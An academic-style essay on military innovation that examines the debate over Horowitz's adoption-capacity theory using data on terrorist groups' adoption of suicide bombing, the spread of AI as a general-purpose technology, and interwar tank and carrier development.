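
Adopting suicide bombing requires a group to change how it recruits and trains, and to accept the loss of its own members. Horowitz gives the example of Al Qaeda, which had money, weapons and committed members in the 1990s but still sent people to learn from Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that had run the first sustained campaign of such attacks. The Provisional Irish Republican Army never adopted the tactic. It was organized like a regular army, and one of its criteria for a successful operation was the safety of its own members.

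Horowitz began with 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006. To remove groups that existed only in name, he kept only those that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. This left 233, of which 41 had used suicide attacks. He lacked usable data on the groups' critical tasks or experiments, so he measured organizational capital only by age, counted in years from a group's founding to 2006.

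He used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. After he accounted for motives, geography and links to Al Qaeda, each additional year of age was associated with about 5 percent lower odds of adoption. A close link to Al Qaeda and a religious motivation each multiplied the odds by about six and a half. An age difference would have to be almost forty years to have an effect that large.

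Age also mattered mainly among religious groups. Horowitz let the effect of age differ between religious and nonreligious groups and found that each additional year reduced the odds of adoption by about 10 percent for religious groups but had no clear effect for the others. The estimated probability of adoption was between 50 and 60 percent for religious groups up to five years old, 27 percent at fifteen years and 15 percent at twenty-two. For young nonreligious groups, it was about 8 percent.

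Horowitz explains this by access to knowledge. Religious networks carried the method between groups, and a flexible group could use it only after learning about it. This is plausible, and the Al Qaeda result supports it. But it means most of the evidence for the effect of organizational age comes from the 75 religious groups in the data, 69 of them Islamic. The result also supports contacts as an explanation as much as flexibility. For armed forces, the equivalent contacts would be allies, advisers and exchange officers, which the theory's two main variables don't include.

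### What does a terrorist group's age measure?

In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reexamined the case of suicide attacks and concluded that it doesn't support adoption-capacity theory. They argue that groups adopt the tactic because they face technologically superior enemies. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli answered him in *Authors' Response* (2015).

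Their most damaging criticism concerns the age variable. Horowitz counted from a group's founding to 2006 even if the group had long since disappeared, so the variable measures only when a group began. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year has an age of 23, although it had no time to develop a bureaucracy.

Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. These groups may have adopted the tactic because they were young and flexible, or people who already wanted to use it may have founded them for that purpose, in which case flexibility would not explain their adoption of it.

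Horowitz replied that his theory concerns founding dates, and that groups founded before 1981, when suicide attacks were not yet an available tactic, should be less likely to adopt them than groups founded later. He ran new tests that accounted for each group's last active year and excluded groups that had ended before 1987. Gilli and Gilli welcomed these tests but pointed out that they still don't separate flexible groups from groups created to use suicide attacks. They added that a group active from 1987 to 1997 saw many more suicide attacks by others than one active from 1977 to 1987, so it had more chance to imitate them whatever its internal structure.

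The two sides also disagree about whether a group's size would be a better measure of inflexibility than its age. Gilli and Gilli cite Clayton Christensen's research on business, in which large companies, rather than old ones, struggle with disruptive innovations. They sorted the groups into four sizes, from fewer than a hundred members to more than ten thousand, and found that larger groups were at least as likely to adopt as smaller ones. If size measures inflexibility, this contradicts the theory. Horowitz replied that his theory draws on a wider body of business research, that size is the wrong measure, and that the categories are too broad, since one covers groups of a hundred to a thousand members. But he had suggested in his original article that larger groups might prove less likely to adopt if data could be found to test this, and his own tests of size gave results much like theirs.

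Gilli and Gilli also object that Horowitz assumed every group was equally interested in the tactic. A group that didn't want it would then look the same in his data as a group that couldn't manage it. To measure motive, they used the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group was fighting, reasoning that a better protected enemy is harder to attack by ordinary means. Groups facing more mechanized armies were more likely to adopt the tactic. Once they included this factor, the effect of Horowitz's age variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models.

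Horowitz objected that suicide attackers mostly strike fixed places such as bases and police stations, so the number of tanks is a poor measure of how well protected the targets are. He also pointed out that the vehicle data stop in 2001, before the decade with the most attacks. Gilli and Gilli replied that about 77 percent of the attacks hit security or political targets, which governments usually guard well, and that mechanization still mattered after they controlled for national income and type of government. They also reran the analysis with vehicle figures from 1981, before the wave of attacks began, to rule out that the attacks had caused the mechanization.

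They also argue that any errors in their measure would only make its effect look smaller than it is. That is generally true of random errors, but the data leave out the years after 2001, when many of the adopters formed, and this gap may not be random.

The criticism of the age variable is convincing, and it leaves Horowitz's strongest statistical result open to several explanations. Organizational flexibility may still matter, because with only 41 adopters, a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance once the model includes other factors. Another possible explanation, which Braun and Genkin (2014) propose in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings*, is that a culture that puts the group before the individual makes adoption more likely.

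The dispute has limited bearing on armed forces in any case. Horowitz restarts the age count for states after a defeat or change of regime, but not for terrorist groups, so an error in one measure doesn't automatically affect the other. Gilli and Gilli praise his work on navies and nuclear weapons. They also say that they drew on his ideas in separate research and found that organizational difficulties hold back the spread of drone warfare.

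### Owning a weapon and using it well

The vehicle data come from Todd Sechser and Elizabeth Saunders, who studied why some countries' armies were more mechanized than others between 1979 and 2001. Their index counts tanks, armored personnel carriers and other armored fighting vehicles per hundred soldiers. An army of 50,000 with 2,000 such vehicles scores 4, regardless of how much its crews train.

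Counting equipment is a sensible way to study what armies buy, but it can't show absorption time, because a newly delivered tank counts as much as one with an experienced crew. A count of countries that own drones has the same limitation, since a country with a few small surveillance drones counts as much as one that has built drones into every battalion.

A yes-or-no measure of adoption also leaves out quantity. The Yale Review of International Studies notes that the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both have rifles, but that doesn't show their relative strength. It also notes that many more countries fly advanced fighter aircraft than operate submarines, although it judges that the two require similar money and organization. If that judgment is right, something else must explain the difference, such as a country's coastline or the threats it faces.

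Horowitz's work on carriers is an exception, because he separates owning the ships from being able to fight with them. He therefore has to judge what counts as a capable carrier force, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

Some researchers measure results in battle instead, which comes closer to measuring effective use than counting vehicles does. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) cites Michael Beckley's study of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, which found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively. One explanation is that these countries have more people with the skills to handle complicated equipment. But a productive economy also pays for better weapons, so the relationship alone can't show how much of the advantage comes from organization.

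The existing data are therefore most useful for showing who acquires a weapon and when. They contain much less information about the years between delivery and competent use, when most doctrinal lag occurs.

### What cheaper and faster design would change

Cheaper design would reduce financial intensity much more for complex weapons that countries buy in small numbers than for weapons they buy in bulk. Suppose a weapon costs $10 billion to develop and $50 million per unit to build. If a country buys 100, each costs $150 million, including its share of the development cost. Cutting the development cost by 80 percent would lower this to $70 million, a saving of more than half. If the country buys 1,000, the same cut would lower the cost of each only from $60 million to $52 million.

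A lower price adds adopters only among states that can reorganize to use the weapon well. Suppose 20 states want a weapon. Eight can afford it and twelve could reorganize to use it well, but only five can do both. If the weapon became free, the number of effective users would rise from five to twelve. The other eight states could own it but not use it well. In the table above, the weapon would move from the carriers' row to the suicide terrorism row, where the ability to change determines who adopts.

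How much a force must reorganize to use a new weapon depends on how much the weapon changes what the force already does, not on how quickly engineers designed it. Faster design could reduce the reorganization needed if engineers used it to make weapons that fit existing units, with familiar controls and spare parts, or increase it if they used it to make unfamiliar kinds of weapon. Buyers would have a lot of influence over which kind engineers make, because they write the requirements.

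Of the three measures of a force's own organizational capital, faster design would help experimentation most. If prototypes became cheaper, the same budget would pay for more trials, and units would learn sooner what works. The gain would be smaller where soldiers' time or training ranges were the scarce resource. Faster design would not broaden a force's idea of its critical task or make the organization younger.

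Horowitz draws on business research in which established companies, like the cavalry, are good at improving an existing method but often bad at replacing it. If new weapons kept making forces' main units obsolete, newer forces would therefore have an advantage, provided they could afford the weapons.

If rivals could design their own version of a weapon in months, they could also catch up sooner wherever money and engineering were the main obstacles. But the first user's lead would still last about as long as rivals took to reorganize if that was the main obstacle, so a force that reorganized quickly would gain more from a new weapon than one that merely designed it first.

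Adoption-capacity theory ranks innovations by how quickly they spread, but neither the theory nor its statistical tests estimate how long a given reorganization takes.

### Artificial intelligence as a weapon or as a new electricity

In 2018 Horowitz considered how AI would spread among armed forces. He called it an enabler with many applications, unlike a single weapon such as a missile or submarine. He thought it would probably spread quickly if companies drove its development and the algorithms that armed forces wanted resembled civilian ones. Countries would then find it hard to keep an early lead, and the gap between the United States and others, including China, could narrow. This follows from his theory because civilian uses reduce a technology's financial intensity.

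He also wrote that the gap would stay open if the most valuable military uses came only from military research, or if only the richest countries could afford the computing power for advanced systems. His 2018 forecasts are therefore conditional, and he did not claim that AI will make armed forces equal.

Ding and Dafoe are more skeptical of rapid catch-up. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, a term economists use for technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving for a long time, have many different uses across many industries, and depend on changes in other technologies for most of their benefits. Screws don't qualify because, although almost every industry uses them, they only fasten things together.

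Factory electrification shows why the benefits of a new technology take so long to arrive. Owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts gained very little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor. The first industrial dynamos (electric generators) appeared in the 1870s, but the full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s, after factory layouts changed and central power stations arrived.

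Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces went through a similar process. The French used electric searchlights against the Prussians besieging Paris in 1870 and 1871. The forts of New York harbor received dynamos for searchlights in 1898. By 1914, about half of the British battle fleet could aim and fire its guns together from a central position. None of these changes was decisive alone. Ding and Dafoe date the end of the transformation to the Second World War, when electricity had spread through most kinds of military work.

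A shortage of electrical skills was one of the bottlenecks. Bradley Fiske, the American officer who had tried to introduce a telescopic gunsight in 1892, had seen ten years earlier that the navy would need electricity. The navy offered no training in it, so he got permission to spend a year studying at an electrical manufacturer's plant. A few officers like Fiske could start experiments, but wide use required many people with ordinary electrical skills, and only schools and civilian industry could supply that many.

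Ding and Dafoe conclude from this that a general-purpose technology favors armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. Their main contrast is between Britain and Russia. In 1904 Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but its weak industry kept its armed forces from taking full advantage of electricity. It didn't reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. Being first to use the technology in one battle was therefore a poor guide to how widely a force could use it.

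Horowitz is partly measuring access to a technology, while his critics are measuring effective use. An algorithm can reach many armed forces within months if its developers publish it or sell it widely, and Horowitz is right that aircraft carriers didn't spread this way. Ding and Dafoe don't count buying one dynamo as adopting electricity, and by the same standard they wouldn't count having one algorithm as adopting AI. Access could spread fast while effective use remained concentrated in countries with many skilled people.

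The electricity case doesn't provide a forecast in years, because it is only one technology and its start and end dates are matters of judgment. Engineers were also still inventing important parts of the system during the fifty years between the dynamo and the productivity gains, so that period includes technical work as well as organizational delay. If AI shortened the technical work, the whole process could take much less than fifty years even if organizations changed no faster than before.

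The case of electricity exposes a gap in the evidence on military innovation. Ding and Dafoe note that Horowitz and Shira Pindyck's systematic review of 60 cases, taken from 73 books and articles, doesn't mention electricity. Researchers mostly study identifiable weapons and methods, so their findings may be a poor guide to a technology that slightly improves many activities.

When engineers use AI to design weapons, the long delay that Ding and Dafoe describe would fall mainly on the designers and factories. They would have to learn new skills and reorganize their work before they got the full benefit, as factory owners did with electric motors. Soldiers can use an AI-designed missile without knowing anything about AI, and if it fits their existing launcher and tactics, they may absorb it as quickly as any other new missile. If the missile itself contains AI that makes decisions in combat,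 they would also need to learn when to rely on it, and their commanders would need rules for its use.

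## Case evidence from tanks, 1918 to 1940

Following particular armies gives a better idea of how long a reorganization takes, and tanks are a good case. Britain, France, Germany and the United States had all used tanks by November 1918, and by 1940 all four had industries able to build good ones, yet they ended up with very different forces.

| Army | First tanks in service | First large experiment | Settled doctrine | First large armored formation |
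|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1916 | 1927 | None that lasted: provisional from 1929, main manual suppressed in 1935 | Permanent tank brigade 1933, Mobile Division 1937 |
| France | 1917 | 1932 | 1921, revised 1936 | Cavalry's light mechanized division 1935, armored divisions 1940 |
| Germany | 1918, then none until 1934 | 1935 | 1921, revised 1933 | Three panzer divisions, 1935 |
| United States | 1918 | 1928 | Not before 1940 | Armored divisions, 1940 |

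"Settled" here means only that the army had an agreed doctrine and taught it. France had such a doctrine almost from the start, and it failed in 1940.

All four armies formed their first armored or mechanized division between 1935 and 1940, although they had started from different places. Posen's theory can explain this, because Germany's rearmament alarmed its neighbors in those years. But tanks had also changed. The tanks of 1918 moved at about walking pace, broke down often and had no voice radio. They could help infantry across a trench but were unsuited to a fast campaign. If tanks suited to mobile warfare existed only from the late 1920s, the doctrinal lag for that kind of warfare was closer to ten years than twenty, and engineering accounts for much of the remaining delay.

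### Britain's experimental force

Britain ran the first large trial of a force that moved entirely in vehicles. In April 1927 the War Office announced that it was assembling the force at Tidworth, near Salisbury Plain. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Experiments* (1927) lists a tank battalion, an armored car company, an infantry battalion with 36 machine guns, artillery, engineers and signalers. *War of the Future*, a press report from that August, lists 45 tanks and four more in a radio-telephone section. An undated film held by the Imperial War Museums shows the kinds of vehicles the army drove around Tidworth: Vickers medium tanks, small Carden-Loyd carriers, half-tracks and the Birch gun, an artillery piece on a tank chassis. The Experimental Mechanized Force, which began work in May 1927, therefore combined tanks with other arms.

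Accounts of the experimental force's performance differ. The Royal Armoured Corps' *The Creation of the RAC* describes it outmaneuvering traditional opponents. *Dangerous Changes* (Kuo 2022), which argues that innovation can make an army worse, stresses the force's failures. In the main exercise of 1927, the force had to seize high ground from an infantry division and a brigade of horsed cavalry, but the infantry marched overnight and got there first. In 1928 the same division, now with some tanks, armored cars and extra artillery, fought the experimental force and a cavalry brigade to a stalemate.

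Neither result came from a fair test. Kuo reports that Major General John Burnett-Stuart, who directed the maneuvers, admitted planning the 1928 exercises to expose the force's limitations. Flags represented anti-tank guns, and the tanks' supporters complained that flags were cheap and easy to wave, while real guns with tractors and ammunition trailers were expensive. The tanks' critics also had a point, since many of the medium tanks broke down even on short trips.

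The force disbanded in February 1929. Laming Worthington-Evans, the Secretary of State for War, had told Parliament that it had fulfilled its purpose and that the army would form two new groups of mechanized units to extend the experiment (Hansard, 1928). He had an interest in presenting the decision favorably, but the army did continue experimenting and made a tank brigade permanent in 1933, so the conservatism of generals may not fully explain the disbandment.

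A lack of money limited what the army could learn. Into the early 1930s, a single experimental medium tank could cost more than the army's whole annual budget for tank experiments. Units therefore trained with too few vehicles, many of them unsuitable.

The army tried a mixed force again in 1934. Colonel George Lindsay of the Royal Tank Corps wanted to combine the tank brigade with motorized infantry, artillery and other arms in a mobile division. His colleague Percy Hobart preferred tanks that operated deep in enemy territory almost alone. Lindsay commanded the trial force, which had three days to get behind an unmechanized infantry division and destroy its supply and command centers. It lost after the defenders blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns. The Royal Tank Corps blamed Lindsay's leadership, but the exercise also damaged his concept and Hobart's gained ground, although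 Lindsay's was closer to what the Germans later used successfully.

### Did the cavalry hold Britain back?

The traditional explanation for why Britain lost its lead in tanks is that cavalry officers obstructed them. This account comes mainly from two of the tank's best-known advocates: J. F. C. Fuller, a staff officer who had worked with tanks in the First World War, and Basil Liddell Hart, a former captain who became a newspaper correspondent. *The British Cavalry 1920-1940* (Evans, 2011) traces how their accusation of a "cavalry ring" spread into popular culture with help from Lloyd George's memoirs and Colonel Blimp, a cartoon character partly inspired by an old officer's letter insisting that cavalrymen in tanks should wear spurs.

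From the 1980s most historians moved away from this view. Robert Larson found that cavalry officers held mixed opinions and were losing ground in the senior ranks, and David French blamed the cavalry's slow mechanization on a lack of funds. Evans concludes that the cavalry neither held back mechanization nor advanced it. He finds that many longer-serving officers supported modernization, while the younger officers of the 1920s and 1930s were the most attached to horses. If he is right, replacing old officers with young ones would not have been enough to change the cavalry.

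Alaric Searle has since revived part of the older charge. In *The Great Doctrine Disaster* (2023), he follows the army's manuals through the whole period and finds that British armored doctrine was coherent and innovative until 1935. Two decisions then derailed it: the army suppressed "Tank Training", a manual due that year, and chose to mechanize the cavalry instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps. The army also stopped coordinating its branch manuals with its general manual on operations, and issued a series of separate training pamphlets. On this account, British doctrine regressed rather than developing too slowly.

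Searle (2023), in *Reactionaries or Realists?*, argues that cavalrymen resented the social consequences of losing their branch more than they disliked machines. Service in India, polo and hunting reinforced the attachment to the horse that Katzenbach described. Because feelings were so strong, the generals looked for compromises.

In 1926, the War Office set up a committee under Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd to study the cavalry's size and cost. The committee sent a questionnaire to 52 officers, 33 of them from its two lists of cavalrymen. It told them to assume that a war on the Continent was extremely improbable, and it excluded tanks from the cavalry formation under discussion. Of the answers tallied on the cavalry's wartime strength, 17 favored keeping it as it was, six wanted to replace three regiments with armored car or machine gun units, and four thought a cavalry division unnecessary.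 In its final report, the committee called it essential to keep the sword or the lance.

In 1934, a year after becoming the army's professional head, Montgomery-Massingberd proposed a Mobile Division that would combine the tank brigade with mechanized cavalry. The War Office chose one regiment, the 3rd Hussars, to test how cavalry might work in motor vehicles. It announced the trial in December 1934 and received the final report the next October, but didn't decide that mechanized cavalry should have light tanks until November 1936, almost two years after the announcement. Most of the retraining began only after that decision.

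The light tank suited a branch that wanted to keep scouting and screening. A 1938 pamphlet said the Mobile Division would provide the mobile part of a field force "in the same way as the old Cavalry Division" had done. Another, in January 1939, described a cavalry regiment with 28 tanks armed only with machine guns. If the regiment met heavy enemy tanks, it was to lure them to a flank or toward friendly anti-tank guns. That summer an army committee was still discussing whether officers of armored units should have horses for training.

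Searle shows convincingly that the wish to save cavalry regiments shaped the Mobile Division and its doctrine. He is more cautious about blaming that wish for the failure to build a good medium tank, which he also attributes to cost and technical difficulty. In May 1937 the War Office had authority in principle for 241 medium tanks, but because of Treasury objections it could order only 164 in the first batch. Searle's evidence conflicts less with Evans's than their conclusions suggest. It may be true both that cavalrymen willingly accepted tanks once the army offered them and that the terms of the offer led to the wrong tanks and the wrong division.

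Searle's alternative, a larger Royal Tank Corps, might not have produced a balanced division either. By 1935 many of the corps's leaders wanted as little infantry as possible.

### The argument that innovation made the British army worse

Kuo sees the tank enthusiasts as the main problem. He theorizes that an army is most likely to harm itself by innovating when its commitments grow while its resources shrink. Its officers then fear that the army can't do its job at all, so they become receptive to radical proposals, interpret experiments too optimistically, and begin to dismantle old methods before they have good evidence for the new ones.

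The British army fits the starting conditions. After 1918 it had to police an empire at its largest extent and deal with unrest in Ireland and at home, and from 1925 it had a treaty obligation to help guarantee Germany's western borders. In 1919 the cabinet told the services to assume there would be no great war for ten years. Megargee (2000), in *The Army Before Last*, calls this a budget decision, because the cabinet ignored a naval study recommending five years and agreed to the assumption while the foreign minister was absent. Army spending fell until 1932.

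Fuller claimed that a remodeled division could equal four or more existing ones in a great war. Light, fast and heavy tanks would support one another, and infantry and artillery would mainly follow behind to occupy the ground. Tank enthusiasts saw this as a way to save men and money, but it meant giving up the method that had worked in 1918, when British infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft attacked together.

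Senior officers accepted much of this. George Milne, the army's head in 1927, told the experimental force it was on the right lines, and thought such a force should normally consist entirely of armored vehicles. Official booklets on armored warfare followed in 1929 and 1931. The last prewar design for the armored division had one infantry battalion, but four later became standard.

To test the effect in battle, Kuo looks at North Africa between February 1941 and November 1942. The open desert was the terrain British tank theorists had hoped for, and Hobart had trained troops there before the war. The British usually began a battle with more infantry, tanks and artillery, and Kuo rates their tanks as at least equal to the German ones. British forces still performed poorly for most of the period. German units combined their tanks with infantry, artillery and well-placed anti-tank guns, while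 British armored brigades often attacked without enough support.

Kuo's account of the British division is strong, and it corrects the common assumption that the more radical army was the better one. His explanation is less secure. He classes Germany as under milder pressure, although the Treaty of Versailles had limited its army to 100,000 men and no tanks while it faced France and Poland. He justifies this by noting that the German government and army both wanted to overturn the treaty, and that rearmament soon followed. Another researcher could reasonably classify the Germany of the 1920s as the more desperate case, yet it did not rush into an all-tank army. Kuo says the German case is a comparison, not a direct test of his theory.

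The desert war is also an imperfect test of the all-tank idea. The Germans had better anti-tank guns, and British crews generally had no high-explosive shell for their 40 mm tank gun, so they couldn't easily suppress an anti-tank gun without help from artillery. This lack of a suitable shell made the flaw in the doctrine more damaging.

Historians still disagree about what British doctrine was. In *Radio to Free Europe*, a study of tank radio, Clark (1998) says that the British army rejected mobile armored doctrine and went to France in 1939 with communications designed for infantry. Kuo says that the army embraced armored maneuver too eagerly. Each description fits part of the army. The tank brigade trained for fast, independent operations, the cavalry regiments scouted, and slow, heavily armored tanks supported the infantry. By 1939 Britain had three uses for tanks but no agreed way of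 combining tanks with the other arms.

### France's settled doctrine

The French army of 1918 had the largest tank fleet in the world, and within three years it had a manual on how large units should fight. The historian Robert Doughty's *The Seeds of Disaster* (1985) remains the standard study of what followed. French commanders taught the "methodical battle," in which the infantry and its tanks advanced a kilometer or two behind an artillery barrage and then stopped while the guns prepared to support the next advance. Senior headquarters controlled the timetable, and junior officers had little freedom to depart from it.

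Doughty finds reasons for this beyond stubbornness. The French had lost about 1.4 million men in a war that seemed to prove the power of artillery and machine guns. In 1928 parliament cut military service to one year, so a wartime army would consist mostly of reservists with little recent practice. A simple, tightly controlled battle looked like the safest way to use them. Kier puts more weight on what officers believed about conscripts. Parliament restored two-year service in 1935, but the revised manual of 1936 kept the central idea.

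The French army made tanks fit this system. The infantry branch wanted tanks that could accompany men on foot, so it bought slow, well-armored ones and spread them among separate battalions. The cavalry had to move into Belgium quickly and delay a German advance, so it bought faster tanks and put them in light mechanized divisions with motorized infantry and artillery. The first of these divisions was formed in 1935, the same year as the first panzer divisions. Unlike the British cavalry, the French cavalry saw its traditional role as a reason to build a balanced mechanized force, so attachment to the horse can't fully explain what went wrong in Britain.

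The French infantry did not get armored divisions of its own until January 1940, which left them less than five months to train before the Germans attacked. On May 15, German tanks caught one division in Belgium while it was still refueling, and another became scattered as its parts traveled by different routes. The divisions' heavy tanks were excellent, but their crews and staffs had had almost no time to learn how to move and supply a whole division.

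### Germany wrote the doctrine first

Germany went through the stages in a different order, developing doctrine while the Treaty of Versailles banned it from having tanks. Between 1921 and 1923, its army published a manual on combined-arms combat that assumed the forces of a modern great power, including tanks and aircraft. German officers followed British and French experiments, practiced with dummy tanks made of canvas over cars, and from 1929 trained a small number of men at a secret school in the Soviet Union.

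Kuo emphasizes how conservative German doctrine was. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army in the early 1920s, wanted a small professional force that would strike before an enemy could mobilize. After the Ruhr crisis of 1923, the army concluded that his plans rested on exaggerated estimates. It also rejected a plan for guerrilla war after it failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. The army was left with the attack method of 1918, in which the different arms worked closely together, and used engines and radios to make it faster.

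German units received their first new tanks in quantity in 1934, and the army formed three panzer divisions in October 1935. Each combined a large tank brigade with motorized infantry, artillery, engineers and anti-tank guns. The divisions weren't immediately ready for a major campaign. Many vehicles broke down on the drive to Vienna in March 1938, and after the Polish campaign of 1939 the army converted its four weaker "light divisions" into panzer divisions. Germany took five or six years from the 1934 deliveries to build a force that could defeat a major army. This is the best available estimate of absorption time for the interwar tank, but it makes adoption look faster than it was because it leaves out more than ten years of earlier thinking and teaching.

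Radio was part of that preparation. Clark describes a system in which each platoon commander's tank could send and receive voice messages, while the other tanks could only receive them. The cheaper receivers let a commander redirect a whole platoon during an attack. The British had worked seriously on tank radiotelephones in the early 1930s but then let the effort stagnate. Clark may overstate his case when he says British doctrine hid the value of radio, since money was also short. But his comparison shows how a doctrine creates demand for a device, because an army that expects its tanks to follow a timetable has much less use for a radio in each one.

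It is hard to say whether the ban on tanks helped Germany. The ban spared the army a fleet of obsolete machines and an established tank branch with its own interests, which fits Horowitz's idea that defeat can free an organization from old commitments. The ban also deprived the army of fifteen years of practical experience. Most armies that lose wars do not become innovative, so defeat can't fully explain German innovation.

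### The United States started late

The American army fought in France with French and British tanks and had its own Tank Corps, but in 1920 Congress abolished the corps and gave tanks to the infantry. This left tank officers with no branch and few routes to promotion, much as Rosen's theory would predict. When the cavalry later wanted tanks, it called them "combat cars" to get around the law.

Tedesco (1995), in *“Greasy Automatons” and “The Horsey Set”*, finds that most American cavalrymen were moderates who saw that armored vehicles could replace the horse. The chiefs of cavalry were the obstacle, because they put unity before mechanization while the branch faced budget cuts and a bitter internal argument. The mechanized part of the branch stayed small, so few officers saw enough of it to be persuaded. The army experimented with mechanization in 1928 and 1930 but had only a mechanized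 brigade at the end of the 1930s.

The US Army created the Armored Force in July 1940, weeks after the fall of France. American tank units entered battle in North Africa in November 1942 with FM radios that gave clearer speech than the German sets, but they suffered a heavy defeat at Kasserine Pass the following February. The Americans went from having no armored divisions to using them in battle in a little over two years, and needed longer to use them well. They had the unusual advantages of a huge industry, two years of other armies' campaigns to study, and the shock of France's defeat, which ended most of the argument about whether to change.

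### What tank design explained in May 1940

Germany won the 1940 campaign in France with fewer and generally weaker tanks than the Allies had. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, Karl-Heinz Frieser counts 2,439 German tanks against 4,204 Allied ones, 3,254 of them French. About three-fifths of the German tanks were Panzer Is and IIs, light models with no gun larger than 20 mm. The figures below are approximate because armor varied between versions.

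| Tank | Army | Thickest armor | Main armament | Men in turret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panzer I | German | 13 mm | Machine guns | 1 |
| Panzer II | German | 15 to 30 mm | 20 mm gun | 1 |
| Panzer III | German | 30 mm | 37 mm gun | 3 |
| Panzer IV | German | 30 mm | Short 75 mm gun | 3 |
| Renault R35 | French | 40 mm | Short 37 mm gun | 1 |
| Somua S35 | French | 45 mm | 47 mm gun | 1 |
| Char B1 bis | French | 60 mm | 47 mm gun, and a 75 mm gun in the hull | 1 |
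| Light Tank Mark VI | British | 14 mm | Machine guns | 2 |
| Matilda II | British | 78 mm | 40 mm gun | 3 |

The standard German 37 mm gun could rarely penetrate the front of a Char B1 bis or a Matilda II. When a small British force with some Matildas attacked near Arras on May 21, German troops had to stop it with field artillery and 88 mm anti-aircraft guns. The best Allied tanks were clearly ahead in armor and guns, although Britain had only a couple of dozen Matilda IIs in France.

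But the last column of the table is part of design too. The commander of a French tank also had to load, aim and fire the turret gun, while the commander of a Panzer III or IV could watch the battlefield and give orders. Most French infantry tanks had no radio, and many of the heavy tanks had radios that sent Morse code. The Char B1 bis used a lot of fuel, and the R35 was too slow to keep up with a mobile battle. French engineers could have built something else, but they designed what the infantry branch asked for, and the doctrine of methodical battle did not require fast tanks or commanders who improvised.

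Design and doctrine are therefore harder to separate than they appear from a list of armor and guns. A faster design process would have delivered more tanks like the R35 sooner, unless the French army had also changed its requirements. Combat might have persuaded the army to change them, but the 1940 campaign in France lasted only about six weeks.

From May 12 to 14, 1940, two of the French cavalry's light mechanized divisions fought two panzer divisions near Hannut, Belgium, and delayed them long enough for French infantry to take up positions to the rear. The light mechanized divisions had a balanced organization and had been developed over several years, and they did noticeably better than the French army's new armored divisions, which had heavier tanks. The light divisions also had good equipment and a limited task, so organization probably explains only part of the difference.

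### Money, geography, the German plan and luck

Lack of money is a good explanation for much of Britain's trouble. According to Megargee, Britain spent 2.5 percent of its national income on arms in 1932, down from 3.5 percent in 1913, and the army came behind the navy and air force when rearmament began. German military spending rose steeply from 1933. But Megargee thinks that conservatism, confused doctrine and a lack of professionalism also kept the British army from making better use of what it had. Money explains much less about France, which had more tanks than Germany, most of them better protected.

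Threat and geography also complicate the comparison. British generals who planned for India and the Middle East were following their government's priorities, and light tanks were a sensible purchase for that work. The United States had an ocean on either side and no obvious need for an armored division until 1940. Both armies had less reason to hurry than Germany's, so organizational failure does not explain all of their delay. France did face a threat, but it wanted to hold its frontier, and Germany was the only one of the four planning to attack.

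The campaign's result depended on the German plan and on luck. The original plan sent the main attack through central Belgium, where it would have met the best French and British forces. After an aircraft carrying German planning papers crash-landed in Belgium in January 1940, Hitler and his generals moved the main attack to the Ardennes hills farther south. The Allies sent their strongest mobile forces north, and seven of the ten panzer divisions reached the Meuse river opposite weaker troops, many of them reservists. If the Germans had kept their first plan, the French might have stopped them, and historians might now consider methodical battle a sound doctrine.

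How each army fought in 1940 is better evidence about its doctrine than the final result. Doughty's *The Breaking Point* (1990) reconstructs the fighting at Sedan, where the Germans crossed the Meuse on May 13. Infantry and engineers crossed in small boats while German aircraft heavily bombed the French defenses, and the tanks followed over a bridge during the night and the next morning. German junior leaders often pressed on without waiting for orders. The French had infantry and tanks nearby for a counterattack, but their commanders spent the night arranging it, and it began the next morning, after German tanks had started to cross. The French doctrine of methodical battle encouraged this kind of delay, which would have mattered under other German plans too.

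Four armies and one decisive campaign are too few to show how much each cause contributed, but they can rule out the idea that an army with more and better-armored tanks will necessarily use them better. They also give reason to doubt that a single cause explains the failures. Attachment to the cavalry went with a poor division in Britain and a good one in France, and enthusiasm for tanks could lead armies away from combined arms as well as toward it.

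Germany's use of Czech tanks may be the most useful evidence about the effect of faster design. In March 1939 Germany occupied the Czech lands and took over their tanks and factories. Less than six months later German units drove Czech tanks into Poland, and in May 1940 they used more than 300 of them in France. Crews had to learn new controls and mechanics needed different parts, but the tanks joined divisions whose organization and methods already existed. The army had needed five or six years to build those divisions.

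## Case evidence from aircraft carriers, 1919 to 1944

The US Navy had a working routine for flying from a single carrier by 1926, and new aircraft fitted into it in the 1930s, much as Czech tanks fitted into German divisions. But the navy went to war in December 1941 without an agreed way for several carriers to fight together. It issued one only in mid-1943, 21 years after its first carrier, USS *Langley*, entered service.

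Carriers allow a closer comparison than tanks because the main navies started from similar positions. Hone and Mandeles explain in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* (1987) that in 1919 Britain, Japan and the United States all had to work new technology into their doctrine and organization while coping with smaller budgets and arms treaties. Britain started well ahead but had fallen behind both other navies by 1941.

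### How Britain lost its lead

British fliers tried many uses of aircraft at sea during the First World War. At the Dardanelles in 1915, they dropped torpedoes on ships that the navy could not reach, and in 1918 they flew from a ship to attack targets too distant for land-based aircraft. Late in 1917, Britain sent the Americans the design of its first purpose-built carrier.

In April 1918 the British government merged the navy's air service with the army's to form the Royal Air Force. The navy kept its ships, but the new service controlled the aircraft and their crews. In 1937 the government decided to return carrier aviation to the navy, and it completed the transfer in 1939. According to van Tol's *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (1997), the naval fliers who had experimented with carrier attacks moved to the Royal Air Force, where promotion depended on believing in long-range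 bombing. The Royal Air Force consistently opposed carriers that could hold more aircraft, because every naval aircraft left less money for bombers. The navy had little reason to press for carriers with room for aircraft it would probably never get.

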